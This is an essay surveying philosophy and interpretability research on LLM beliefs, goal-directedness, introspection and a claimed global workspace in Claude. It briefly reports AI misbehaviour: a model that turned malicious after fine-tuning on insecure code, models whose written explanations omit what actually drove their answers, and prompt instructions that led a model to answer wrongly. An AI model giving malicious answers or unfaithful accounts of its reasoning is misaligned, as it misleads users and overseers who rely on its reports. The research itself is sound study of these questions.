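Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, favours the thread. A system has what he calls "quasi-beliefs" if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer, whether or not it really believes anything. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that philosophers will eventually have to decide whether these are real beliefs. That may be so, but we have to say which entity has them whether they are real beliefs or only quasi-beliefs.

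In 2025, Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman took an interpretationist approach, looking for the entity whose behaviour is best predicted by a simple, coherent set of beliefs and desires. They rejected the model as a whole, because no such set fits all its conversations, and chose the instance instead. They proposed that the instance desires to be helpful, honest and harmless, and to achieve any goals in the prompt.

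Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance to the thread because a model stores activations for each word as it processes a conversation and uses them later. If a service switched models after "His hunger", the new model would receive those words but not the first model's stored activations, which include the plan to end the line with "rabbit". It would have to form its own plan, and might end the line with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that such a conversation contains two minds in succession.

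Beckmann and Butlin also take seriously the possibility that a model's personas are the believers. They describe an experiment in which further training on insecure computer code made a model give malicious answers to about half of a set of unrelated questions, as if it had taken on a new character. They also ran a small experiment on Qwen 3 32B, after a long conversation had led the model to call itself a "ghost in the machine". When they altered the stored activations for its own earlier words, it called itself a "language model" in all ten trials. An interpretationist might predict such a model better by treating its characters as separate believers. An objection to separating them is that the new character keeps access to everything stored under the old one, much as a person keeps their memories after a change of personality.

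Smolin and Wilder tested the difference between a model and its instances by branching. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason five separate times about each of 30 cases per domain, without asking for a number. They then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. The instance's effect on the belief could still be small. For example, if all the answers about a patient fell between 14% and 16%, the choice of reasoning would barely change the model's estimate.

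They also branched all 16 prompts. Answers given after one piece of reasoning usually helped to predict answers given after another, so instances of a model seem to share many beliefs. Answers given after the same reasoning generally predicted each other better, sometimes much better. An interpretationist can therefore attribute a rough estimate to the model and a more exact one to each instance.

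The experiment doesn't separate the virtual instance from the thread, because the same model always continued the reasoning. Researchers could give DeepSeek's reasoning to Gemma and ask Gemma for the probabilities. If Gemma's answers matched DeepSeek's, an interpretationist could attribute a single belief to the whole thread. If they didn't, Beckmann and Butlin would have behavioural evidence that the believer changes when the model does.

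## Goal-directedness measured from behaviour and from internal states

In the test with kidney patients and werewolves, each prompt told the model what to aim for, so its answers could reveal only its beliefs. Other researchers have tried to measure goal-directedness, the degree to which a system's behaviour is organised around bringing about some outcome. Some score behaviour alone, while others look inside a network for the goal or for a plan to reach it.

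### A mouse at a fork

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) presents a formula based on Dennett's idea that we can credit a system with a goal when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. In the paper's example, a mouse at a fork can tell whether the cheese is on the left or the right. A researcher who suspects that the mouse wants the cheese writes this goal as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, here 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

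She also needs to know how a mouse with this goal would behave, and some mice are more reliable than others. For each level of success, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random behaviour that achieves it, so that the prediction assumes as little as possible about the mouse. When there is one choice to make, this behaviour picks each option with a probability proportional to e^(β × utility). If β is 0, the mouse chooses at random, and as β grows, it takes the cheese more and more reliably. The score is the largest value, over all possible values of β, of the average of

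ln(predicted probability of the option chosen) − ln(1 / number of options)

The right-hand term is what someone guessing at random would get. For a series of choices, the researcher adds up the results.

Suppose the mouse takes the cheese branch 90% of the time. The best prediction is also 90%, which requires a β of about 1.10. The average logarithm of the predicted probability is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.325. Random guessing gets ln 0.5 = −0.693, so the score is the difference, 0.368. MacDermott and colleagues give the results for 80% and 100%, and the same arithmetic gives the others.

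| Takes the cheese branch | Best β | Average logarithm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −0.693 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.69 | −0.500 | 0.193 |
| 90% | 1.10 | −0.325 | 0.368 |
| 100% | infinite | 0 | 0.693 |

The score measures how strongly the behaviour supports the goal hypothesis over random choice. If the 90% mouse takes the cheese branch nine times and the other branch once, that sequence is about 40 times as probable under the cheese hypothesis as under random choice. A mouse that takes the cheese branch only 10% of the time also scores 0.368, because such consistent avoidance is also unlikely under random choice. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, since halving β then gives the same prediction.

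If the researcher doesn't know the goal, she can try many utility functions and keep the highest score. But she has to decide which outcomes the functions can depend on. If they can depend on the mouse's own movements, any mouse that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly those movements. MacDermott and colleagues point out that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would be uninformative for the same reason.

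### Correcting for ability

A mouse with a poor sense of smell might take the wrong branch one time in five while doing its best. A researcher who doesn't know about its nose would score it at 0.193, the same as a mouse that smells perfectly and often doesn't bother. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, correct for this by comparing a system's performance with what it could achieve if it made full use of its abilities:

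(actual result − random result) / (best result given its abilities − random result)

With the same utilities, random choice averages 0 and a mouse that is right 80% of the time averages 0.6. If 80% is the best it can do, its score is 0.6 / 0.6 = 1. If it could have been right every time, its score is 0.6 / 1 = 0.6.

Measuring goal-directedness from behaviour is difficult because it requires knowing what a system could have done. Everitt and colleagues gave language models tasks that divide into parts, and also tested each part separately. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, after measuring the blocks with an instrument that was typically off by about 10%. It could measure each block as often as it liked and average the results. In a separate test, the model only had to estimate one block's height. The researchers used its errors in that test to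 simulate how tall its towers would be if it measured just as carefully when building.

They tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in the spring of 2025. All eight measured each block fewer times when the measurements were part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured every block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped only a little.

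This measure compares a model's performance with what its separate abilities would allow, so a model can score high without performing perfectly. No model was perfect at planning two equal towers and then building them despite random disturbances, but two scored close to 1 because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4o scored lower because it was nearly perfect at building specified towers but did no better than the others when it also had to plan them.

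A low score has other possible explanations. A model may have trouble combining its abilities, though the models' written reasoning usually showed that they knew which steps to take. A model may also be pursuing a different goal. Everitt and colleagues note that companies may have trained models to finish promptly and answer briefly, and a model that measured each block only once might be pursuing those goals effectively.

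### No cheese, a black hole and the size of a goal

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) object to both kinds of measurement. They imagine a mouse in a maze without any cheese. Every route is equally good for getting cheese, so wandering at random looks the same as pursuing it. They conclude that the 2024 definition counts any system as directed towards things it can't affect.

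The formula already meets this objection. If every option has the same utility, the predicted behaviour is random whatever β is, and the score is 0. Rajcic and Søgaard concede this in a footnote, but reply that 0 is also the highest score available in that maze, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. That is true, but the score they share is still 0. The same answer applies to a stone that can't move towards the cheese. It also applies to a mouse that falls into a black hole whichever way it turns, as long as the researcher gives both branches the same utility. If she thinks the mouse might care how soon it falls in, she is testing a different goal.

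The measure is limited, however, because a mouse that spends hours searching every corner of a maze with no cheese also scores 0 for wanting cheese. MacDermott and colleagues accept that a low score may only mean that the researcher measured the wrong things, so she would have to test this mouse in a maze that contains cheese.

The objection about how finely to describe a goal still applies to the formula. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, cheese right now, or relief from hunger. If the same piece is there on every run, "this piece" and "any cheese" get exactly the same score. Swapping the piece would distinguish those two, but there would always be other descriptions left to distinguish. A theorem by MacDermott and colleagues makes the problem worse. It implies that if the mouse's choice affects its hunger only through the cheese, the mouse scores at least as high for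 wanting the cheese as for wanting relief from hunger. The score therefore can't be used to tell which is the means and which is the end.

One of their experiments had a similar result. They rewarded a simulated agent for reaching any square in a region, and widened the region from one square to four. The agent's score for the goal of reaching the region fell, because a larger region is easier to reach by accident. But its score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest squares, as it would if its goal were to reach only those.

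Rajcic and Søgaard also describe two mice that can see each other move. If one turns away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable. They conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and that a score shows only how well a researcher's model fits a system.

The goal-directedness score depends on which outcomes the researcher considers, just as speed depends on the choice of reference frame. Two observers who agree on the frame will agree on the speed, and two researchers who agree on the outcomes and watch the same mouse will calculate the same score. But the formula does not determine a single correct description of the mouse's goal.

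Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside a system won't help identify its goals, because different systems can pursue the same goal by different means. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is evidence against a single test that identifies goals from the raw weights of any network. It has little bearing on whether goals can be identified by closely studying one network's activations and changing them.

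### A maze network with two destinations

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. In training, the cheese was always within the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top-right corner. A score based on behaviour in the training mazes could hardly have separated these two goals, because they led to nearly the same moves.

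Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. The researchers could predict the network's choice 82.4% of the time using three distances in each maze, one of which was the straight-line distance to the cheese. Among mazes where the cheese was the same number of steps away, the network was more likely to go for it if it was closer in a straight line, even though the network couldn't walk through walls.

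The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations laid out like the maze. In 11 of them, the activations were high where the cheese was. When the researchers replaced these channels' activations with those from a maze with the cheese somewhere else, the network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases. Activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place changed the move in only 11%. Raising just one of the 32,768 activations often sent the network past the real cheese to the corresponding part of the maze. This didn't work for every location, and moving the real cheese redirected the network better than editing all 11 channels did, so the network must also have tracked the cheese in ways the researchers hadn't found.

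Mini and colleagues call these channels goal representations, but they seem closer to a belief about where the cheese is. Moving the pin on a hungry man's map sends him to the wrong restaurant but doesn't change his hunger. Whatever corresponds to wanting the cheese would be in how the rest of the network uses the location. Mini and colleagues also found a change to the activations that made the network less likely to go for the cheese. It often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, so it too may have altered a belief.

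### Plans in Sokoban and in verse

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares and can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error. Its designers had given it no model of the game and no procedure for searching through moves.

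The researchers trained linear probes on the network's internal states to predict, for each square of the board, whether the network would later push a box off it and in which direction. They trained similar probes for the network's own path. Both did far better than probes trained only on the board. The decoded directions usually formed routes from boxes to targets, which grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels the network first planned an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made it stand still for five turns, its plans predicted its later actions more accurately.

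They then built levels with a short route, which the network took by default, and a long one. The researchers changed the network's activations to mark the squares on the short route as ones it would never use, and to point it towards the start of the long one. The edit succeeded only if the network solved the level by the long route. At the network's last layer, this happened 98.8% of the time for the network's own path and 80.6% for the path of a box. Random changes of similar size succeeded 27.8% and 4.1% of the time.

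*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the mechanism in a network of this kind. Certain channels store future moves, and the filters between them encode how each move changes a position. The network extends a route one square at a time by applying these filters repeatedly. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along the route and erase its last few steps, so the network can switch to a different route.

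Bush and colleagues' edits changed the Sokoban network's route, but the boxes still ended up on the targets. Similarly, when Jack Lindsey's group suppressed Claude's feature for "rabbit", the model ended its line with a different rhyme. In both cases the researchers blocked one means and the network reached the same end by another. Such persistence is one of the main reasons we attribute goals to people and animals, but it doesn't require a separate state that represents the goal. The Sokoban network starts its routes from the targets on every board, so its goal may consist only in how it builds plans.

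### A language model in a grid world

The maze and Sokoban networks each learned one game. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for goals in a general language model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They gave it a grid as text, with symbols for walls, open squares, its own position and the goal, and had it choose one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 to 15 squares across and from completely open to maze-like.

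The model chose an optimal move every time on open grids but only 66.6% of the time on the most maze-like ones. The researchers then rotated the grids, reflected them, flipped them along the diagonal, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on its performance. If the model had been relying on a tendency such as moving right, reflecting the grids should have lowered its performance.

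A key distracted the model more. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. In these grids, 97.2% of the model's moves were optimal, and 75% of the rest were towards the key. This suggests that the key attracted the model, since in an open grid a quarter to a half of random moves would bring the model closer to any given square. However, the researchers don't report how often wrong moves would lead towards the key by chance. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

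Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress, as in many games. It might instead have mistakenly believed that it would need the key. Telling the model that there is no door could distinguish between these explanations, since that should correct the mistaken belief without removing the association.

The researchers also trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations just before and just after it reasoned in writing. Before the model reasoned, a nonlinear probe identified about 75% of squares correctly. It placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but was poor at finding walls. After the model reasoned, the probe's accuracy fell to about 60%.

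Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the next move right 41.5% of the time using activations from before reasoning and 66.5% using those from after, compared with 25% for guessing. For longer sequences, the probe did better with the activations from before reasoning. With these, it got the first five moves all right 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. Beating chance is weak evidence of a plan, because routes often continue in the same direction and a probe could learn that pattern without detecting any plan. Still, the difference between short and long sequences suggests that the activations represent a rough version of the whole route before reasoning and mainly the next step by the end.

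These decoded maps could help to distinguish a mistake from a lack of goal-directedness, because a move that is wrong on the real grid may be right on the grid as the model represents it. On average, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves were optimal on the decoded map, which Arghal and colleagues take as a sign that many of its failures come from an imprecise map. Some of these matches must be due to chance, because two of the four possible moves are often optimal. The decoded map also fit the model's overall behaviour less well than the real grid did, since about 87% of the model's moves were optimal on the real grid and 82.5% on the decoded map.

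It isn't clear that the model uses these maps. The researchers copied in activations from runs where the model or the goal was in a different place. This changed the model's moves only when they did it at every layer at once, and only at the text of the grid or at the last position before the move. Changing a single layer at the positions where the probes had found the maps had no effect. Because the language model's maps have not passed the kind of test that the Sokoban plans passed, they are much weaker evidence of a goal that guides behaviour.

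### Three accounts of a goal

These experiments are relevant to three accounts of what a goal is. In MacDermott and colleagues' formula, a goal is the outcome that best predicts what a system does. For a representationalist, it is a target that the system represents and uses to guide its behaviour. Mini and colleagues suggest that trained networks may have several goals, each triggered by particular circumstances.

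Editing the cheese channels shows the advantage of looking for a represented target. The edit leaves the maze unchanged, so anyone who expects the network to go to the visible cheese is wrong, while a researcher who knows about the channels predicts the route correctly. A supporter of the predictive account can reply that the network still aims to reach the cheese but now has a false belief about where the cheese is. That also predicts the new route, but nobody could have known about the false belief without looking inside the network or waiting to see where it went. Lewis can give this reply because his interpreter may use facts about the brain, but someone who allows only behaviour as evidence cannot.

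The effect of straight-line distance best distinguishes between the accounts. If the network had one stable goal and weighed how hard it was to reach, only the number of steps should matter. Cheese just behind a wall would be no more attractive than cheese the same number of steps away down an open corridor. But the network favoured the cheese behind the wall, as one would expect if seeing cheese nearby triggers a drive to approach it. Mini and colleagues found much the same in more than a dozen networks trained with the cheese in larger or smaller regions. A defender of the predictive account can explain this with a utility function that values cheese more when it is near, but such a function only restates the triggered drive in mathematical form.

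Someone who thinks the network has a single goal could answer that it misjudges the length of a route, using straight-line distance as a rough guide. Researchers could check this by looking for the true number of steps in its activations. If the network represented that number, used it to find its way and still preferred the cheese behind the wall, misjudgment wouldn't explain the preference.

The Sokoban results support the view that the network represents a target. A network that only reacted to nearby boxes and walls would probably get stuck when researchers ruled out its usual route, but this one solved the level another way. The accounts may therefore be true of different networks, depending on how they learned. A Sokoban network is rewarded for getting boxes onto targets all over the board, whereas the maze network could earn nearly all its reward by heading for the top right and approaching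 any cheese it came near. If that explains the difference, a network trained with cheese in every part of the maze should stop favouring the corner, and straight-line distance should affect its behaviour less.

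## What complete access to a network can and cannot settle

Researchers could read every activation in the maze network, yet it remains unclear whether the network had one goal or several drives. David Lewis posed a similar problem about a person he called Karl: "Given P, the facts about Karl as a physical system, solve for the rest." The rest was what Karl believes, desires and means. Lewis didn't think anyone could do this in real life, because nobody has all the facts about a person's brain. Chalmers points out that researchers have very nearly all the facts about a neural network, but they don't yet know how to solve for the rest.

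### What a thought log would need

The thought log that Chalmers proposes, a running list of a network's attitudes, would be a solution for that one network. Lewis had already suggested a form for the entries: Karl believes or desires, to a certain degree and at a certain time, what a certain sentence expresses. The list could never be complete, because someone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or snowing, that it is raining or the moon is made of cheese, and so on without end. Chalmers would settle for the attitudes that are active at a given moment, or the most important ones, ideally with the reasons for each.

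Existing methods each provide part of this.

| Method | What it provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | Places where activations affect a stated fact | Facts that nobody thought to ask about |
| Probes | Whether the network marks a chosen proposition as true | Goals, and propositions without labelled examples |
| Sparse autoencoders | An open-ended list of active features | How the features combine, and whether the model believes or wants the result |
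| The model's written reasoning | Whole sentences, sometimes with goals and probabilities | Assurance that the sentences match what produced the answer |

One serious problem is that a model's explanation of its answer can leave out what influenced that answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A for new questions and wrote explanations that didn't mention the pattern.

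In 2024, Jiahai Feng, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt came closer to a log of the propositions a model represents. They combined probes for names and countries with the tags that bind a name to a country, which let them read off whole propositions, such as that Greg lives in Italy. These propositions stayed accurate even when malicious instructions in the prompt led the model to answer wrongly. But the researchers had to decide beforehand which kinds of fact to look for, and their method doesn't distinguish believing that Greg lives in Italy from supposing it for a story.

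### A processor playing Donkey Kong

In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested how much one can learn from complete data about a system that engineers already understand. They simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor used in early Apple and Atari machines, including all 3,510 of its transistors. They ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on the simulated chip and studied it with the methods neuroscientists use on brains.

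"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" reports tests of neuroscience methods on a simulated chip running video games. Disabling the transistors one at a time revealed some that only Donkey Kong needed. Each of these performs a tiny step, such as part of an addition, that one game happened to depend on, so it would be a mistake to call them Donkey Kong transistors. Other transistors were active in step with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, though the chip has no part for handling brightness. None of the analyses revealed that the chip fetches instructions from memory and carries them out one by one, which is how a textbook would explain it.

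Much evidence about networks, like the Donkey Kong result, shows that removing a part makes one ability disappear. Better experiments let researchers predict more than a failure. When they edited Othello-GPT's activations to flip a disc, they could say which moves should become legal. Nanda and colleagues found the encoding in a network that others had already recorded in full. They didn't need more data because they looked for "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

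### Two explanations of one lamp

More than one explanation of a network may correctly predict the effect of every intervention. Suppose a tiny network controls a lamp that should be on when an odd number of three switches are up. The network could check whether switches 1 and 2 differ and then take switch 3 into account, or it could check whether switches 2 and 3 differ and then take switch 1 into account.

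The network has a single unit. Its activation is switch 1 + 2 × switch 2 + 4 × switch 3, where each switch is 1 if up and 0 if down. A fixed function then turns the lamp on if the activation is 1, 2, 4 or 7.

| Switches 1, 2, 3 | Activation | Do 1 and 2 differ? | Do 2 and 3 differ? | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| down, down, down | 0 | no | no | off |
| up, down, down | 1 | yes | no | on |
| down, up, down | 2 | yes | yes | on |
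| up, up, down | 3 | no | yes | off |
| down, down, up | 4 | no | yes | on |
| up, down, up | 5 | yes | yes | off |
| down, up, up | 6 | yes | no | off |
| up, up, up | 7 | no | no | on |

Suppose only switch 1 is up, so the activation is 1 and the lamp is on. One researcher thinks the network checks whether switches 1 and 2 differ. To change that answer from "yes" to "no" while leaving switch 3 down, she sets the activation to 0 or 3, and the lamp goes off, as she predicted. A colleague thinks the network checks whether switches 2 and 3 differ. To change that answer from "no" to "yes" while leaving switch 1 up, he sets the activation to 3 or 5, and the lamp goes off, as he predicted. All their other tests succeed too, but the network actually stores the positions of the switches and looks up the answer, without making either comparison.

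In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) searched small networks trained on logical functions for every explanation that met the usual standards. They found that different parts of a network could each reproduce its behaviour, one part could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could fit the same network.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that researchers can match almost any algorithm to almost any network if they may use any mapping between the algorithm's variables and the network's activations. The usual test of a match is to copy a variable from one run of the algorithm into another, make the corresponding change in the network, and see whether the two give the same output. With nonlinear mappings, Sutter and colleagues got agreement in over 80% of cases from networks with random weights. Because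 these networks had learned nothing, most of the agreement must have come from the mapping.

### Does a stone run every program?

Philosophers had already argued over a similar result. Hilary Putnam claimed in 1988 that every ordinary object runs every program of a simple kind. For example, a program might alternate between states A and B. If A means "at 10 or 12 degrees" and B means "at 11 or 13 degrees", a stone that warms in the sun from 10 to 13 degrees goes through A, B, A, B. Searle similarly wrote that some pattern of molecular movements in the wall behind him matched WordStar, a word processor of the time. He concluded that whether something computes depends on an observer, so computation can't be what makes a brain a mind.

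The usual reply is that a program also specifies what would have happened with different inputs, whereas Putnam's labels describe only what the stone did that afternoon. This answers the stone example but not the lamp example, where both procedures give the right result for every setting of the switches. Chalmers saw in 1996 that an object that kept a record of its inputs could still meet this condition too easily, so he also required separate variables in the program to correspond to separate parts of the object. That requirement excludes both procedures for the lamp, because its only unit carries every variable. It is harder to apply to a language model, whose features share the same units.

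Interpretability researchers more often require the mapping to be linear. With a single unit, one threshold must then separate "yes" from "no". No threshold puts activations 1, 2, 5 and 6 on one side and 0, 3, 4 and 7 on the other, so the network has no linear representation of whether switches 1 and 2 differ. The same is true of switches 2 and 3. Sutter and colleagues describe a dilemma in which researchers who allow only linear mappings may overlook real representations, while those who allow any mapping can find whatever they look for.

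Some restrictions on mappings seem reasonable. Researchers can fit the same kind of mapping to an untrained network and count only how much better it fits the trained one. They can also require a mapping to work on cases they didn't use to fit it, and prefer simple mappings, as McCarthy did in his reply to Searle about ciphers. However, the network's weights and activations don't determine any of these requirements. Lewis likewise needed principles beyond the physical facts about Karl to work out what Karl believes and desires.

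### Facts outside the weights

On externalist theories, what a state is about depends partly on things outside the system. In a 1979 example from Tyler Burge, a man tells his doctor that the arthritis in his joints has spread to his thigh. He is mistaken, because arthritis affects only joints. But if he had grown up in a community that also used "arthritis" for pains in the thigh, the same brain state would have been a belief about a different condition, and it might have been true.

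If Burge is right, nobody could log Karl's beliefs about arthritis without knowing how his community uses the word. Teleosemanticists would say that an interpreter also needs a network's training history, and Putnam would add its surroundings, which determine whether "water" refers to H₂O. Chalmers's two main answers are to let the interpreter use these outside facts, or to log only what he calls narrow content, which depends on internal states alone. A log of narrow content would contain "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water". That should be enough to predict what a system will do, because a robot and its duplicate on Putnam's other planet will fill a kettle in the same way.

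Many of the facts outside a trained network are also on record. A company can keep its training data and every earlier version of the weights. But even full records wouldn't settle whether training selected a state for tracking bats or for tracking the judges' opinions about bats, since that depends on which theory of content is correct.

### Cappelen and Dever's objection

Cappelen and Dever, who think language models have minds, argue that interpretability can't discover mental states by itself. They consider a race between four people in which exactly two tie. Claude correctly answers that there are 36 possible results, since there are six ways to choose the pair and, for each pair, six ways to order it and the other two runners. If Claude gives only the number, a sceptic may say it didn't reason, because there is nothing but linear algebra inside it. Cappelen and Dever reply that Claude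 might have reasoned even if researchers looked for the steps and failed to find them.

Cappelen and Dever imagine a speaker whose brain contains a grammar module that she doesn't use when she talks. She relies on remembered sentences and shortcuts, and the module occasionally checks the results and corrects the shortcuts. They think she is following the rules of grammar even while the module is idle. A linguist who corrects her could even take the module's place. Someone who recorded her brain activity as she spoke would find the shortcuts but not the rules she was following.

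This is a good argument that following a rule can depend on a history of correction, but the mechanism is still relevant. The speaker's shortcuts will probably fail on sentences unlike any that the module has checked, and a researcher who had found the shortcuts could predict where. Folk psychology also covers how someone reached a conclusion on a particular occasion, as in Inspector Clouseau's case, and the speaker's history of correction doesn't show that.

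Cappelen and Dever also deny that finding something inside a network is enough to establish what it represents. Researchers sometimes generate the image that activates a unit most strongly, see a dog's snout in it and call the unit a snout detector. But the image is only an arrangement of pixels that the researchers interpret as a snout. Cappelen and Dever compare this to discovering that a pattern of neurons in the shape of Argentina lights up whenever you think about Aristotle, which would not show that you were thinking about Argentina.

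Cappelen and Dever are right about pictures of this kind, but researchers can get better evidence by checking whether the unit responds to snouts in ordinary photographs, and whether suppressing it makes the network miss dogs it would otherwise recognise by their snouts. On theories that explain content by information and use, positive results would be evidence that the unit represents snouts. Cappelen and Dever allow that such data could support conclusions about content when combined with philosophical argument, so their disagreement with Chalmers is smaller than it first appears.

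Friedman and Duede suspect that even perfect access to a model's internals might be neither necessary nor sufficient for finding out what it desires, since desires are evident in what a system does across many different situations. That seems true of desires, but someone with a copy of the network can also put it in as many situations as she likes and record its activations in each.

### Planting a thought

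A model's reports about itself would be a convenient source for a thought log if they were reliable. Conversation alone can't show that they are, because a model trained on human writing can describe an inner life whether or not it has access to one. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) checked such reports against a state he had planted. He added the activation pattern for a concept to Claude's activations, told Claude that he might have injected a thought, and asked whether it noticed one. When he injected the pattern for text in capital letters, Claude reported something like loudness or shouting before it had written anything that could have given it a clue.

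*Introspection or entropy?*, a sceptical re-examination of the concept-injection experiment, reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 named the right concept about 20% of the time under the best settings. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues also found that models missed many injections, but the models never reported one when there was none. A bias towards answering "yes" therefore couldn't have produced these results.

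Detecting an injected thought is easier than identifying its content. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on large open models, which often detected that something unusual had happened but could not identify it. Their wrong guesses tended to be common words for concrete things, such as "apple". This counts as some awareness of one's own state, but a thought log must also record the content.

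*Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a small DeepSeek model trained to report injected concepts. The model then identified some concepts that this training had not included, such as "volcano". Its reports may be more useful than Claude's, but they are weaker evidence of whether ordinary training produces introspection.

Lindsey also used injected concepts to test whether a model keeps track of its intentions. He inserted an out-of-place word into the model's response and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. When he also injected the matching concept into the model's earlier activations, it was more likely to accept the word as its own. So its answer depended partly on its earlier internal state, not only on whether the word suited the text.

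### A workspace in Claude

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 that specialised processes, operating separately and unconsciously, do most of the brain's work. On his global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace where many of these processes can use it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026) reported a similar workspace in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

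They began by looking for whatever the model was in a position to put into words. For each layer, they calculated how a slight change in the activations would affect the model's final activations, at that point in the text or later, and averaged the result over a thousand texts:

*J* = average of ∂(final activations) / ∂(activations at this layer)

Multiplying the current activations by *J* estimates which words they dispose the model to produce, now or later. The averaging removes effects specific to one context. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the part of the activations that a few such words can account for. This part makes up less than a tenth of the variation in the activations.

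When the model completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appeared in the J-space, though it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped it for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps gave the expected answer on 70% of 50 such questions. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the researchers found 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers of Claude Opus 4.5. These are the kind of silent intermediate steps that Cappelen and Dever's sceptic doubted.

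In another experiment, the researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then answered that the passage was in French, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author who wrote in that language. But when it had to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. An interpretationist would have trouble deciding which language the model believed it was reading. Access to the activations at least explains the conflict, because it shows that the model's reports and inferences depended on the J-space, while the information that guided its writing didn't.

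Gurnee and colleagues calculated *J* from the network itself before looking for any particular algorithm, so a flexible mapping is less likely to explain their results than Sutter and colleagues' matches with random networks. Their method selects directions by their effect on words, which partly guarantees that changing the J-space will change what the model reports, but doesn't guarantee an effect on silent reasoning. To test for that effect, the researchers found the pattern for an intermediate step without using *J* and split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as expected in 61% of cases, and swapping the much larger outside part did so in 28%. The latter figure fell to 6% when they stopped the J-space from changing in response.

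The J-space is still far from a log of the model's thoughts. The method finds only concepts that the model can write as a single unit of text, and it lists these concepts (for example, "spider", "legs" and "eight") without showing how they are related.

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the brain version of the theory, wrote a commentary at Anthropic's invitation (Anthropic, *External commentary*). *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) calls the finding a landmark but also lists differences from the brain. When someone sees a picture at the threshold of visibility, brain activity either spreads widely or dies away, with little in between. Dehaene and Naccache thought an early draft hadn't shown anything like this in Claude. Later analyses found that the model's early layers represent an ambiguity, while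 later ones quickly settle on one reading. People can hold only three or four items in mind, whereas the J-space held about 25 words at a time, though these seemed to belong to about six distinct ideas.

Other differences may matter more. The brain's workspace depends on loops that keep activity going, while a transformer passes information through its layers once per token. Its only loop is that the text it produces becomes part of its next input. Claude also has no body, and conversations don't change its weights.

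Dehaene and Naccache suggested further tests drawn from research on human consciousness. In one, the model read about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and had to name either the country or a different one. Removing "France" from the early layers of the J-space hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to fail when asked for a different country. Similarly, people seem to need consciousness to deliberately hold back an obvious answer, but not to give it.

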